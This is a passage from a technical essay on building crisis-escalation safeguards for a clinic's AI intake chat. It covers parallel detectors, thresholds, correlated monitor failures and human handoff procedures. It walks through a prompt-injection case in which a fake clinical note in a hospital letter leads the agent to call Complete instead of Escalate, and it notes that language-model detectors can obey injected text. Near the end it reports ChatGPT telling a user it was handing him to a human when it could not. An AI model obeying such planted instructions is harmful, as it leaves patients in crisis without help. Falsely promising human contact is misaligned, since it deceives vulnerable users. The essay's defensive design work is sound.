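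During a hold, the patient should see a message that explains that the chat has a fault, gives the numbers of the clinic and the crisis line, and offers a way to ask for a call. The web page should carry a copy of this message so that it appears even when the server is down. According to the NRC, a reactor's protection system must fail into a safe state, or another acceptable one, if it loses power or its connection. For many machines the safe state is "off", but a chat that goes silent may leave a frightened person alone. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues warn that paywalls or usage caps that cut someone off during a crisis conversation can make the distress worse.

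HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as cutting the power, from active protection, which needs continued action and depends heavily on power and other supplies. A crisis path is active protection because it works only if a message gets out and a person acts on it. The notification therefore needs a safe default too. If nobody accepts an alarm within the time the clinic has set, the software tries the next person on the list.

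A detector outage at a busy hour would put hundreds of sessions on hold at once. A separate alert for each session would cause the flood of false alarms that an attacker might want, so the software should send a single outage alert that lists the sessions nobody has checked.

Treating every doubtful statement like a broken detector would disrupt far more conversations. Lyu and colleagues' system assigned the most cautious value to any fact the model couldn't determine. On 500 health prompts, chosen because they sound risky but are mostly harmless, the system blocked 80 replies, appended a referral to 364 others, and left 56 unchanged. If it had ignored undetermined facts, it would have blocked 24. If it had sent them all to human review, staff would have received 431 of the 500 conversations. After seeing these results, the two clinicians kept the cautious default, although Lyu and colleagues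 have no evidence that it catches crises the alternatives would miss. For an intake agent, it is more practical to reserve the hold for technical failures, which should be rare, and to handle doubtful statements through the detector's threshold.

### One disclosure through two designs

Suppose someone has added a fake clinical note to the letter from Dana's old hospital, claiming that another service is dealing with her mood and instructing intake software not to raise it. Dana then writes that some nights she can't see the point of carrying on.

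With tool-call escalation, the model accepts the note, replies kindly about sleep and calls Complete instead of Escalate. Only the model has checked her words for danger, and the summary a clinician opens the next morning mentions poor sleep.

On the parallel path, the detector reads Dana's sentence first. It never receives the letter, so the false note can't influence it. If it flags the sentence, the server latches the alarm, sends the clinician on duty an alert with Dana's exact words, and shows Dana the approved text. If she then writes that she is just tired, the clinician sees that message too, and the alarm stays on.

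The detector could easily miss such an indirect sentence. If it does, the server calls the agent, which acts on the letter and tries to finish the refill. The software won't close the session until the last PHQ-9 question has an answer, so Dana sees the question. She chooses "several days", which raises the alarm. If she chooses "not at all", no alarm goes out and nobody calls her that night, but the same thing would have happened without the letter.

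For attacks that arrive in documents or stored notes, the parallel path lowers the miss rate to about that of sessions without an attack. It should also lower the miss rate in those sessions, because the detector and the screening rule catch some crises that the agent misses.

The path protects less against hostile text in the patient's own message. If a browser extension rewrites what Dana types, as in Lee and colleagues' threat model, the detector receives the altered version too.

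### Layers that fail for the same reason

A second layer adds much less protection if it fails whenever the agent does. The table lists some possible second layers, ordered roughly from least to most independent of the interviewing model.

| Second layer | What could defeat it together with the agent |
|---|---|
| The same model, called again with the whole conversation | The hostile letter, the model's own blind spots, an outage at the supplier |
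| Another supplier's model with the whole conversation | The hostile letter, cases that language models generally find hard |
| Another supplier's model with only the patient's text | Altered text, cases that language models generally find hard |
| A small classifier on different servers with only the patient's text | Altered text, very indirect language |
| A rule applied to a screening answer | An altered web page, a patient who hides the crisis |
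| A crisis number printed on the appointment letter | A patient who doesn't want help |

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a scheme in which several AI validators check the same decision. It assumes validators are likely to fail together if they share a model family, prompt template or set of retrieved documents, unless measurements justify a lower estimate. Using different suppliers isn't enough to establish that validators fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that suppliers train on overlapping public data, and cites a finding that combining models improved reliability by less than half of what independence would predict.

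The arithmetic shows how much a small shared cause matters. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of crises for reasons of their own. If those reasons are unrelated, both layers miss the same crisis in 10% × 10% = 1% of cases. Now suppose a shared cause, such as a cloud outage, also disables both layers in 3% of crises. Let *c* be the share of crises affected by the shared cause, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ the layers' own miss rates in the remaining crises. Then

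joint miss rate = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*₁ × *p*₂ = 3% + 97% × 1% = 3.97%

In the invented service with 100 crises, both layers would miss about four patients instead of one. If the 10% miss rate the clinic measured for each layer already included the shared cause, the joint miss rate would be about 3.5%.

When most joint misses come from a shared cause, improving the layers or adding another helps little. Halving both layers' own miss rates to 5% lowers the joint miss rate only to 3.2%, and adding a third layer exposed to the same cause lowers it only to 3.1%. Halving the rate of the shared cause lowers it to 2.5%, even if neither layer's own miss rate improves.

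*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the effect on gates that check what a software agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. The test used 560 actions that a gate should block. Two language-model judges from the same vendor each missed 10.5% of them, and 5.2% got past both judges, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed more than either judge, at 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

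Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would miss equally often:

effective layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. The two judges amounted to 1.3 layers, and the rules plus one judge to 2.1. The invented pair with the shared outage comes to about 1.6, since each layer misses 12.7% in total. Judges from different vendors had no clear advantage over judges from the same vendor.

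These results favour combining a detector with screening rules over combining two language models, though the exact numbers won't carry over to crisis detection. No attacker adapted to Yang's gates, and although Yang found no link between the failures of the rules and those of the judges, there was too little data to show that they fail independently. A different kind of layer must also be effective, and the rules missed 52.9% of the actions they were not written for.

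Each of the main shared causes of failure needs its own remedy. The clinic can avoid a shared base model by choosing a different kind of detector, and it can log which model version answers each call. One of Yang's judges ran on a version other than the one requested in 50 of its 112 batches, so a supplier could in principle move the agent and the detector onto the same model without the clinic noticing. Altered input is harder to remedy, because everything that depends on the patient's browser may receive the same false text. A telephone number that the patient already has on paper avoids the browser. To guard against a cloud outage, the clinic can run the detector with a different provider from the agent and send alarms by telephone as well as over the internet. At Cerebral, the script ran on Amazon's cloud and posted to Slack, so an outage at either could have delayed alarms. But Cerebral's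 staff also reviewed the messages that the detector hadn't flagged, which gave a patient in crisis another way to reach the specialists.

The person who answers the alarm is also a layer of protection. HSE typically assumes that a plant operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. If a clinic's responders failed at the same rate, 13.6% of crises in the two-layer example would not get the right response, and removing the shared outage would lower that only to 10.9%.

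### Lost context and clumsy interruptions

Designers may object that a separate detector classifies sentences without the surrounding conversation, and that fixed text is a clumsy response to someone in distress.

A separate detector can still read the conversation. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, the classifier sits outside the chat model and receives each message with all earlier turns. When it finds a risk and the pass-gate confirms it, the system gives the chat model a protocol for its reply. Psychologists rated the replies in conversations with simulated patients, and the estimated share of proper escalations rose from 63% to 89% with GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% with Qwen3.5-27B. The estimates have wide margins of error, and the researchers work for Sword Health, a company with an interest in such products. In about 35% of the conversations with a risk,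 the system first reacted at least one turn later than the psychologists would have.

Giving the detector more context can expose it to injection again. If the agent asks Dana about thoughts of self-harm and she answers "sometimes", a detector that reads only her side will miss the meaning. If it also reads the agent's side, a hostile letter may mislead it by influencing what the agent writes. The server can run the detector twice, once on her words alone and once on the whole exchange, and raise the alarm if either run flags a crisis. Because no component can lower an alarm, the added context can cause extra false alarms but can't cancel a true one.

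The complaint about clumsiness is harder to answer. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16 about chatbots that refuse to discuss a mental-health problem or redirect the user. The participants were mental-health professionals and people who use chatbots for support. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), they rated the short-term effect of such refusals at 3.49 on average and the long-term effect at 4.07. The scenarios came from news reports and online discussions, which overrepresent bad experiences, and none involved a clinic that would call the patient. Still, a patient could easily take a standard paragraph with a hotline number as a dismissal.

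Participants in Tang and colleagues' study wanted chatbots to explain their limits early, keep a supportive tone when they refuse, offer help that fits the person's situation, and remain available afterwards. Clinicians can write fixed text that meets most of these requests. At the start, the chat can tell Dana that staff will see anything that suggests she may be in danger. The crisis text can read: "A clinician here can see what you wrote and will call you tonight. If you can't wait, call or text 988." The clinic may use those words only if someone is on duty to make the call. The software should also keep her refill request open for that clinician, so that she doesn't have to start again because she answered honestly.

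A patient who mentions a suicide attempt from twenty years ago may still find the interruption heavy-handed. For less urgent flags like this, a builder could let the agent keep replying under a protocol, next to a banner that the agent can't remove. In the *Risk Governance* tests, such guided replies didn't significantly reduce rapport with GPT-5-chat and slightly improved it with Qwen, although the psychologists who rated rapport often disagreed. When the patient needs a call within minutes, fixed text is better, because the letter that silenced the agent could also influence a guided reply.

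## Choosing the detector and setting its threshold

A parallel path helps only if its detector flags the crisis. If the detector misses Dana's remark about not seeing the point of carrying on, the clinic must rely on the screening question and on an agent that a hostile letter may already have misled.

Most detectors score text and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold of any such detector catches more crises but also causes more false alarms. A better detector catches more crises for the same number of false alarms.

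### CMD-1, a word list with a simple classifier

Cerebral's detector, CMD-1, is a useful precedent because the company ran it on live traffic and published the results in 2023. It looked for suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence and self-injury. Swaminathan and colleagues report that it first checked each message against a list of 275 words and phrases that are common in crisis messages. Messages containing none of them were classed as non-crises. The rest went to a logistic regression, a statistical model that gives each word or short phrase a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. The weights came from 1,202 messages that trained labellers had sorted into crises and non-crises.

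To set the threshold, the team asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. After discussion, they settled on 20. The team then chose the threshold that minimized the number of false alarms plus 20 times the number of missed crises, which was a probability of 0.01.

Patients sent 102,471 messages in October 2022, and roughly one in 180 indicated a crisis. Swaminathan and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.975 and a positive predictive value of 0.66 for their detector, so about two in three flagged messages were real crises. With the detector in use, staff saw crisis messages within minutes instead of hours.

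But the reported sensitivity seems to cover only the regression. To reach 97.5%, the regression must have flagged 516 of the 529 crises among the 9,795 messages that passed the word list. The paper's table of message characteristics shows that the word list had already removed 28 crises, but its failure analysis mentions 4. The whole system caught 93% of crises (516 of 557) if the first count is right, or 97% (516 of 533) if the second is.

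Even the lower figure may be too high. Crisis specialists checked every alarm, but a missed crisis was counted only if another staff member noticed and reported it. All other messages counted as non-crises.

Specificity varied far more. It was 97.0% for messages that had passed the word list. It was higher across all messages, between 99.4% and 99.9% each day, because the routine messages that the list had stopped also counted as correct. On an earlier set of 481 messages, it was only 12% at the same threshold. Many of those messages came from the week before a recorded crisis, and the team believes that such messages are harder to tell from real crises. A clinic should therefore ask a supplier for results on messages like its own, such as refill requests from tired patients.

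For a builder today, the weakest point of CMD-1 is that its word list could keep a message from reaching the classifier. The four misses in the failure analysis used phrases that weren't on the list, and Dana's sentence could be missed in the same way. A list is still worth having because it works almost instantly and can't follow an injected instruction. But it should only be able to raise alarms, never to exclude a message from the other detectors. It also needs a separate version for every language the clinic serves.

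### Classifiers that learn from examples

CMD-1's regression weighs words and short phrases, so it has trouble when a patient expresses an idea in new words. Many newer classifiers start from an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Messages with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they share few words, and the classifier learns which numbers indicate a crisis.

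*A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) compared a word-frequency model with a neural network that used embeddings, on 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a crisis-counselling app. Counsellors had rated about 15% of the conversations as higher risk. The word-frequency model found 39.5% of those, with a specificity of 97.8%. The neural network found 62.0%, with a specificity of 92.9%.

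The network detected a much larger share of crises than the word-frequency model, but the two models' thresholds struck different balances between missed crises and false alarms. The area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases across all thresholds, was 88% for the word-frequency model and 90% for the network, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect ranking. Lowering the word-frequency model's threshold would probably have closed much of the gap in sensitivity, but it would also have produced more false alarms.

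The labels were also uncertain. When four reviewers reread the 32 higher-risk conversations that the network had missed, they judged only 17 to be higher risk. A detector's measured sensitivity therefore depends partly on who labels the conversations.

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, compared an embedding classifier with a language-model judge, a general model that decides whether a text meets a written definition. They were looking for risky behaviour in chatbots' replies, such as claiming to have emotions. Their rates therefore don't apply to patients' messages, but the comparison of methods is still informative.

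| Method | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | Judge calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier on embeddings | 76% | 74% | 100% |
| Language-model judge | 80% | 78% | 0% |
| Both in sequence | 86% | 76% | 73% |

When the two ran in sequence, the judge checked only the messages the classifier had flagged, and a flag stood only if the judge confirmed it. This saved money and removed false alarms, but sensitivity was slightly lower than with the judge alone. Saving a fraction of a cent per message does not justify that loss in a crisis path.

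Some small classifiers are available ready-made. Sword Health has released MindGuard, a family of classifiers trained for mental-health conversations, and reports an area under the curve of up to 98.2%. Psychologists helped the company distinguish actionable danger from ordinary therapeutic talk. General safety filters tend to confuse the two because they look for sensitive topics. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* is small enough to run on an ordinary processor. It screens only what a chatbot writes, so a clinic could use it to monitor the agent's replies but not to detect a patient's disclosure.

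### Language models as detectors

The highest published accuracy comes from a language model with a detailed prompt. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025; later version in *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Nelson, Wong and colleagues tested such a filter from Verily, a health-technology company that employs nearly all of them. They used language models to help write 1,800 simulated messages, and two clinicians labelled every message. Half the messages were crises, either of a single kind, out of eight, or a mixture. The team also used 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from a public NVIDIA dataset, and compared the filter with two general safety tools.

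| Detector | Verily's messages: sensitivity | Verily's messages: specificity | NVIDIA's messages: sensitivity | NVIDIA's messages: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA's guardrail | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

OpenAI's tool probably did badly on Verily's messages because they included neglect, psychosis and other crises that the tool was not built to find. It performed much closer to Verily's filter on suicide and self-harm, but it still missed almost one in eight of those messages, so a clinic should not rely on a general moderation tool alone.

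Verily's own figures should also be discounted, partly because the non-crisis messages in its dataset concerned matters such as appointments, insurance and diet, which are easy to tell from a crisis. Nelson and colleagues project that the filter would have a positive predictive value of 72% on that dataset if 2% of messages were crises. With the lower specificity from NVIDIA's messages, that value would be about 12%. 91% of the simulated crisis messages stated the danger explicitly, and every message was in English and stood alone. A sensitivity of 99% on such messages is weak evidence of how the filter would handle Dana's sentence.

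*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) provides better evidence on indirect speech. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from an online suicide forum into four levels of severity, and the researchers tested how well various methods reproduced those levels. Because all the posts came from the same forum, the test measured grading, not detection. Dana's remark would probably belong to the level for passive thoughts of death without a plan, which was the hardest level for every method. No method scored above 0.33 for this level on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and the word-frequency models never assigned a post to it. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only 54 such posts.

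Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, gave the best overall result with a prompt that defined each level in clinical terms. It took 0.56 seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent per post. Claude Fable 5 cost seven times as much and agreed less often with the psychiatrist who labelled the posts. Asking Haiku to reason before answering made it worse on the long forum posts but slightly better on single sentences, which are closer to what patients type in a chat. The psychiatrist had also written the prompt, which gave the prompted models an advantage. Still, the results suggest that a clinic can afford a language model as a detector and that the most expensive model isn't necessarily the best.

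The main drawback of a language-model detector is that it can follow instructions in the text it reads. A browser extension that rewrites Dana's message could therefore insert instructions for the detector. Builders can reduce this risk by allowing only a few fixed answers and treating anything else as a detector failure, but an injection could still produce the wrong permitted answer. SonderMind, a mental-health company, runs its guardrails as separate language-model calls. According to AI Engineer, which runs a developers' conference, an engineer on the project reported that this made the guardrails harder to bypass through prompt manipulation or gradual pressure, but also slower and more expensive. A clinic would need to test that on its own detector, and Nelson and colleagues also want adversarial tests before anyone uses their filter in care.

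### Single messages and whole sessions

Detectors that read one message at a time miss crises that emerge gradually. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested models on parts of Chinese group chats. The models recognised harmless conversations from the first 30%, but often needed most of the conversation to recognise suicide attempts, the most dangerous category. A detector should therefore run after each new message and read the whole session so far.

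A detector that runs on every turn has different error rates for whole conversations than for single turns, because each turn is another chance to detect a crisis or raise a false alarm. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* reports that the system it tested flagged 57% of the individual turns that psychologists considered unsafe and 92% of the unsafe conversations. Specificity fell from 96% per turn to 85% per conversation.

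The size of the effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose a detector has a specificity *s* for each message, a session contains *n* messages, and the errors are independent. Then

session specificity = *s*ⁿ

If a detector has a specificity of 97% per message, 54% of harmless 20-message sessions would pass without an alarm. To reach 97% per session, it would need a specificity of about 99.85% per message. Errors tend to cluster in the same sessions, so the actual share of harmless sessions flagged is probably smaller than this calculation implies. A clinic still can't treat a supplier's per-message figure as a per-session one.

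Late detection matters more in intake than in long supportive conversations. In 55 of 264 unsafe conversations, the *Risk Governance* system raised its first flag at least two turns later than the psychologists did, although the psychologists often disagreed about the exact turn. In a six-message refill chat, the patient could already have left by the time a flag came two turns late.

Most of this evidence is in English. Language models and some embeddings can handle many languages without new training, but their scores may shift between languages, so a threshold that works in English may be too high in Spanish. A clinic should have native speakers test the detector in every language it offers. The software could send sessions in untested languages to staff for review.

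### Rules that clinicians can check

When a language-model judge misses a crisis, the clinic often can't tell why. In October 2026, Lyu and colleagues published four clinician-written rules that address this problem. A language model answers factual questions about an exchange, and ordinary code applies the rules to the answers. Each verdict comes with the rule and facts that produced it.

Lyu and colleagues compared their rule system with a judge that used the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, and received the same rules but gave its verdict directly. One rule requires a recognised crisis line in any reply to someone in crisis. Each method missed 2 of the 13 replies that broke this rule. The rule system wrongly flagged 39 of the 81 other replies, and the judge wrongly flagged 23. The rule system took 14 seconds per exchange and the judge took 4. Both exceeded the three-second limit in the pseudocode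 for Dana's clinic.

The rule system's advantage is that developers can locate its errors. The judge flagged 55 of 65 replies for lacking a crisis line when they already contained one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether the reply contained a crisis line, it detected it in 54 of those 55 cases. So the model could read the number but did not apply the rule correctly. The rule system can't make this mistake, because it finds the number by exact text matching.

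A rule system of this kind has no numerical threshold, but its definitions have the same effect. After a revision that included a narrower definition of acute distress, the system's crisis signal flagged 15 of 18 relevant messages instead of 17, and wrongly flagged 30 of 76 other messages instead of 55. The clinic would have to decide whether 25 fewer false alarms justify two more missed crises.

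The same revision also unexpectedly raised the share of blocked replies from 6% to 16% on 500 separate prompts, mainly because the researchers had reworded the questions to the model. Even a small change to such questions therefore calls for a full retest. Lyu and colleagues don't consider the system ready for users, and its high rate of false alarms supports their view. Recording the facts behind each alarm would be useful with any detector.

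### Comparing the detectors

The sensitivities below come from different tests and thresholds, so they don't rank the detectors.

| Detector | Sensitivity in one test | Speed | New language | Indirect speech | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 95% or 99% at Cerebral, depending on the count of misses | Almost instant | Needs a new list | Misses phrases not on the list | Can't follow instructions |
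| Word-frequency classifier | 40% on SafeUT conversations | Almost instant | Needs new training data | Weak | Can't follow instructions |
| Classifier on embeddings | 62% on SafeUT conversations | Fast | Depends on the embedding | Better if the training data include it | Can't follow instructions, but crafted text may lower the score |
| Language-model judge | 99% on mostly explicit messages | About 0.6 to 4 seconds | Often works, needs testing | Better, still unreliable | Can follow injected instructions |
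| Rules applied to extracted facts | 83% on 18 messages | 14 seconds | Needs translated questions and local rules | Depends on the model that supplies the facts | Injected text can falsify the facts |

Dana's clinic could reasonably run a small language model with a clinician-written prompt alongside a trained classifier. The language model is more likely to interpret her sentence correctly, while the classifier doesn't take instructions and can run on the clinic's own servers if the language model's supplier has an outage. Either one should be able to trigger escalation on its own. A word list takes so little to add that the clinic may as well include one.

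### What the interviewing model adds

The interviewing model should also be able to raise alarms, because it catches some crises that a separate detector misses. Stamatis and colleagues' audit of the chatbot Ash gives some idea of how much this adds. Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, so an independent audit would carry more weight. The audit covered only users who had agreed to share their data for research, who may differ from others.

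In Ash's separate classifier, an embedding model trained on real conversations raises flags, and a slower language model then checks each one before the crisis banner appears.

The researchers drew 10,000 sessions from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. A language-model judge read each session four times. September sessions needed one positive reading to be flagged, and December sessions needed three. Clinicians then reviewed the flagged sessions that the classifier had missed.

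| Sessions | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Missed by the classifier and reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed by clinicians as real | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, and the model gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| Confirmed, and neither layer gave crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

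These counts allow a rough estimate of the effect of an attack on the conversational model. If all 456 sessions that the classifier flagged involved a real risk, adding the 80 it missed gives 536 at-risk sessions. With both layers working, 3 of these (0.6%) received no crisis resources. If an injection stopped the model from providing crisis resources in any session but left the classifier working, the number would rise to 80 (15%).

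Clinicians did not review the 456 sessions, so some may have been false alarms. If only half were real, silencing the model would leave 80 of 308 sessions without resources, or 26%. Neither calculation includes crises the judge missed, though the judge found all six in a random sample of 600 sessions. The audit also counted a crisis as handled once resources appeared on the screen, which is much less than a call from a clinician.

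Stamatis and colleagues don't report how often the model gave resources in the 456 sessions, so the opposite case, an outage of the classifier, can't be calculated. But the known counts justify letting both layers raise the alarm, because the model catches most of the crises that the classifier misses in normal operation, and the classifier still catches most crises during an attack.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

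Suppose Dana's clinic handles 10,000 sessions a month, 1% of which involve a crisis, and its detector has a per-session sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 97%.

- Real crises flagged: 100 × 0.98 = 98
- False alarms: 9,900 × 0.03 = 297
- Positive predictive value: 98 ÷ (98 + 297) = 25%

Three in four alarms are false, even though the detector is better than most in the studies above. The same detector would have a positive predictive value of about 3% on a refill line where one session in 1,000 involves a crisis, and 63% in a therapy service where one in 20 does. A clinic therefore can't rely on a supplier's positive predictive value if the supplier's other customers see different patients.

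Moving the threshold changes the balance. The middle row of the table shows the detector from the example, and the other rows show invented results for the same detector at a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Crises missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 90% | 1 | 990 | 9% |
| Middle | 98% | 97% | 2 | 297 | 25% |
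| High | 90% | 99.5% | 10 | about 50 | 64% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches eight more crises and adds about 247 false alarms, or 31 for each additional crisis. Lowering it from middle to low catches one more crisis and adds 693 false alarms. Under Cerebral's ratio of 20 false alarms to one missed crisis, the high threshold would be the best choice, even though it misses ten patients. A clinic that would accept 100 false alarms to catch one more crisis should choose the middle threshold.

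The ratio also gives a threshold directly if the detector's scores are accurate probabilities. When a missed crisis counts as much as *r* false alarms, the total cost is lowest if the system raises an alarm whenever the probability of a crisis exceeds

1 ÷ (1 + *r*)

For a ratio of 20, that gives a threshold of 4.8%. Cerebral's team settled on 1% instead, because its model's scores were not accurate probabilities. Almost a third of the messages in its training data were crises, compared with about half a per cent in live traffic. A clinic therefore has to choose its threshold by testing several on its own labelled sessions, and test again whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

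Staff time also limits the choice of threshold. Slingshot's researchers made their judge stricter between September and December because the first setting had sent clinicians more false positives than they could keep reviewing. At 20 minutes per alarm, the middle threshold would take Dana's clinic about 132 staff hours a month. If the clinic has fewer hours than that, alarms will wait in the queue, and some of the crises the detector caught will not get a timely response.

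Using two thresholds can ease this conflict. SonderMind (2026) uses three responses in its public set of borderline cases: carry on, show crisis resources and continue, or stop the conversation. Dana's clinic could call every patient above the high threshold within minutes and have a clinician read the sessions between the high and middle thresholds the same night. The clinic would make about 140 calls and read 255 sessions. If each session takes two minutes to read, the total time falls from 132 hours to about 55, but eight of the 98 patients whose crises the detector caught would wait longer for a call.

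The clinic also has to plan for alarms from the agent. If the agent wrongly escalated 1% of the sessions without a crisis, it would raise 99 false alarms a month. The clinic can reduce that number by improving the agent's instructions or giving its less urgent alarms a lower priority, as long as a person still reviews each one.

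## Getting from an alarm to a person

Detecting a crisis helps Dana only if someone then talks to her. The server can latch an alarm and send a notification within a second, but it can't ensure that anyone reads it. The notify, respond and confirm links therefore need a procedure that names a person and sets a time limit for each step.

### The handoff, step by step

The procedure below is for Dana's clinic at ten in the evening. The time limits are placeholders, and each clinic has to choose limits its staff can meet.

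1. The server alerts one named clinician on duty, through an app and by telephone. A shared inbox is a poor recipient, because everyone can assume that someone else is reading it.
2. The alert shows Dana's exact words, when she wrote them, what raised the alarm, her phone number, where she is tonight and a link to her record. The agent's summary comes last, labelled as the agent's.
3. The clinician presses "accept" within three minutes. Opening the alert doesn't count. From then on the clinician is responsible for Dana until another person accepts her.
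4. If nobody accepts, the server tries the backup clinician, three minutes later the clinical lead, and after ten minutes everyone on the list.
5. The clinician calls Dana within ten minutes of accepting, checks that it is really Dana and that she can talk freely, finds out how much danger she is in, and agrees with her what happens next.
6. The clinician records who answered, what they found and what they arranged. Only then can an authorised person clear the alarm. A voicemail or a delivered text message leaves the case open.

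A clinic could reasonably base its alert on the one from Cerebral's detector, CMD-1, which Swaminathan and colleagues describe as a post with the message, the time the patient sent it, identifiers and a link to the patient's chart. The clinic should add the patient's phone number and current location, since Dana may not be at the address in her record. The software can ask for both at the start of every session. Asking only after a disclosure would delay the call and might make Dana think the clinic was preparing to send the police.

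If Dana needs more than the clinic can offer, the clinician should bring the next service into the same call (a warm handoff). *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites research in which warm handoffs were significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety.

What Dana reads in the meantime should depend on the state of the alarm.

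| State of the alarm | What Dana reads |
|---|---|
| Nobody has accepted yet | "We are contacting a clinician now. If you can't wait, call or text 988." |
| A clinician has accepted | "A clinician has read your message and will call you within ten minutes. You can also call or text 988." |
| Ten minutes without acceptance | "We haven't reached a clinician yet. Please call or text 988 now. We will keep trying." |
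| The clinician called and got no answer | "A clinician just tried to call you and will try again in five minutes. If another number is better, write it here." |

A clinic that can't staff handoffs at night could pay a crisis service to accept them. Otherwise it should switch the agent off when the staff go home and leave patients a plain refill form with the crisis number on it. If the agent asks a patient about sleep at ten in the evening, the answer may reveal a crisis, and someone has to be there to respond.

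### Cerebral's response times

At Cerebral in October 2022, the daily median time between a patient sending a crisis message and a specialist triaging it was 8 to 13 minutes. Before the company introduced CMD-1, an internal analysis had found that the average response time to chat messages was over nine hours.

Most of the remaining delay came from the script running only every ten minutes, since the specialists triaged each post within about a minute. Checking each message as it arrives could remove most of that delay, if the clinic's staff watch for posts as closely as Cerebral's did.

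CMD-1 very probably sped up review, but the comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because the old figure is a mean and the new one is a median. If staff review nine messages after 10 minutes each and a tenth after 90 hours, the median is 10 minutes and the mean is just over nine hours, so the same ten messages produce both of Cerebral's figures without any improvement. That example is extreme, and the old median may well have been several hours too, but Swaminathan and colleagues don't report it. The old figure also covers chat messages in general, while the new one depends on the detector's posts. A crisis that the detector missed reached the specialists by the ordinary route, and its delay probably isn't in the new median.

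The comparison is even weaker evidence of benefit to patients. The measured time ended when a specialist pressed a button to mark the message as appropriately or inappropriately flagged, and nobody timed the first contact with the patient. There was no control group, so changes in staffing or policy could have contributed to the faster times. The researchers, several of whom worked for Cerebral, left effects on hospital admissions and emergency visits to future work. The result shows that staff looked at dangerous messages sooner, which is necessary for helping patients, but the study didn't establish whether patients benefited.

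Swaminathan and colleagues also cite a comparison from Crisis Text Line, which used a model to move high-risk texters up its queue. Their median wait fell from 8 minutes to 3, and the 75th percentile, the wait that a quarter of them exceeded, fell from 35 minutes to 11. This is another before-and-after comparison without patient outcomes, but it at least uses the same statistics for both periods. A clinic should track its slow cases in the same way, because the median wait can be short even when some patients wait until morning.

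### Alarms that nobody acts on

The best-known allegation that a system detected a crisis but no effective response followed concerns a consumer chatbot. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm content and that no effective intervention followed. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

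A clinic can fail in the same way on a smaller scale. The person on duty may be with another patient, or may have swapped shifts without updating the rota. Software that counts a delivered notification as a completed handoff will then record the alarm as handled when no one has responded. Requiring the recipient to accept the alarm prevents this, because an unaccepted alarm goes to the next person.

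Many services answer messages in the order they arrive, so an urgent message can wait behind a dozen routine ones, and a flood of false alarms makes the wait longer. Services should sort the queue staff see by urgency, then by waiting time, and show a separate warning when the oldest unaccepted alarm passes its time limit.

### A crisis number in place of a handoff

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that she had spent months confiding in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry, while her parents, her closest friend and, according to her mother, her human therapist didn't know how serious her condition was. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it.

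OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT encourages people at risk to contact someone they trust or a professional, and directs them to local crisis resources. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, said someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a human trained in assessing suicide risk. Giving a person in distress a phone number leaves every further step to them, though one case can't show that a handoff to a trained person would have changed the outcome.

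The person may also not get through. Swaminathan and colleagues note that the national lifeline responded to only about 30% of incoming chats and 56% of texts in 2020. Those figures predate the launch of 988 in 2022 and shouldn't be used to judge the line's current performance, but a clinic that relies on an outside line also depends on that line's staffing.

As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that passed self-harm cases to direct human support. They argue that a system that ends the conversation and displays a number isn't necessarily giving adequate support. A consumer chatbot may not know who or where the user is, but Dana's clinic has her name, number and record, and it employs clinicians who can call her. The crisis line should therefore be her fallback while she waits for their call.

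### An agent that promises a human

In November 2025 CNN reported on the chat logs of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan who had died by suicide and whose parents were suing OpenAI. According to the report, ChatGPT told him it was letting a human take over, and when he asked whether it could do that, it replied that it couldn't.

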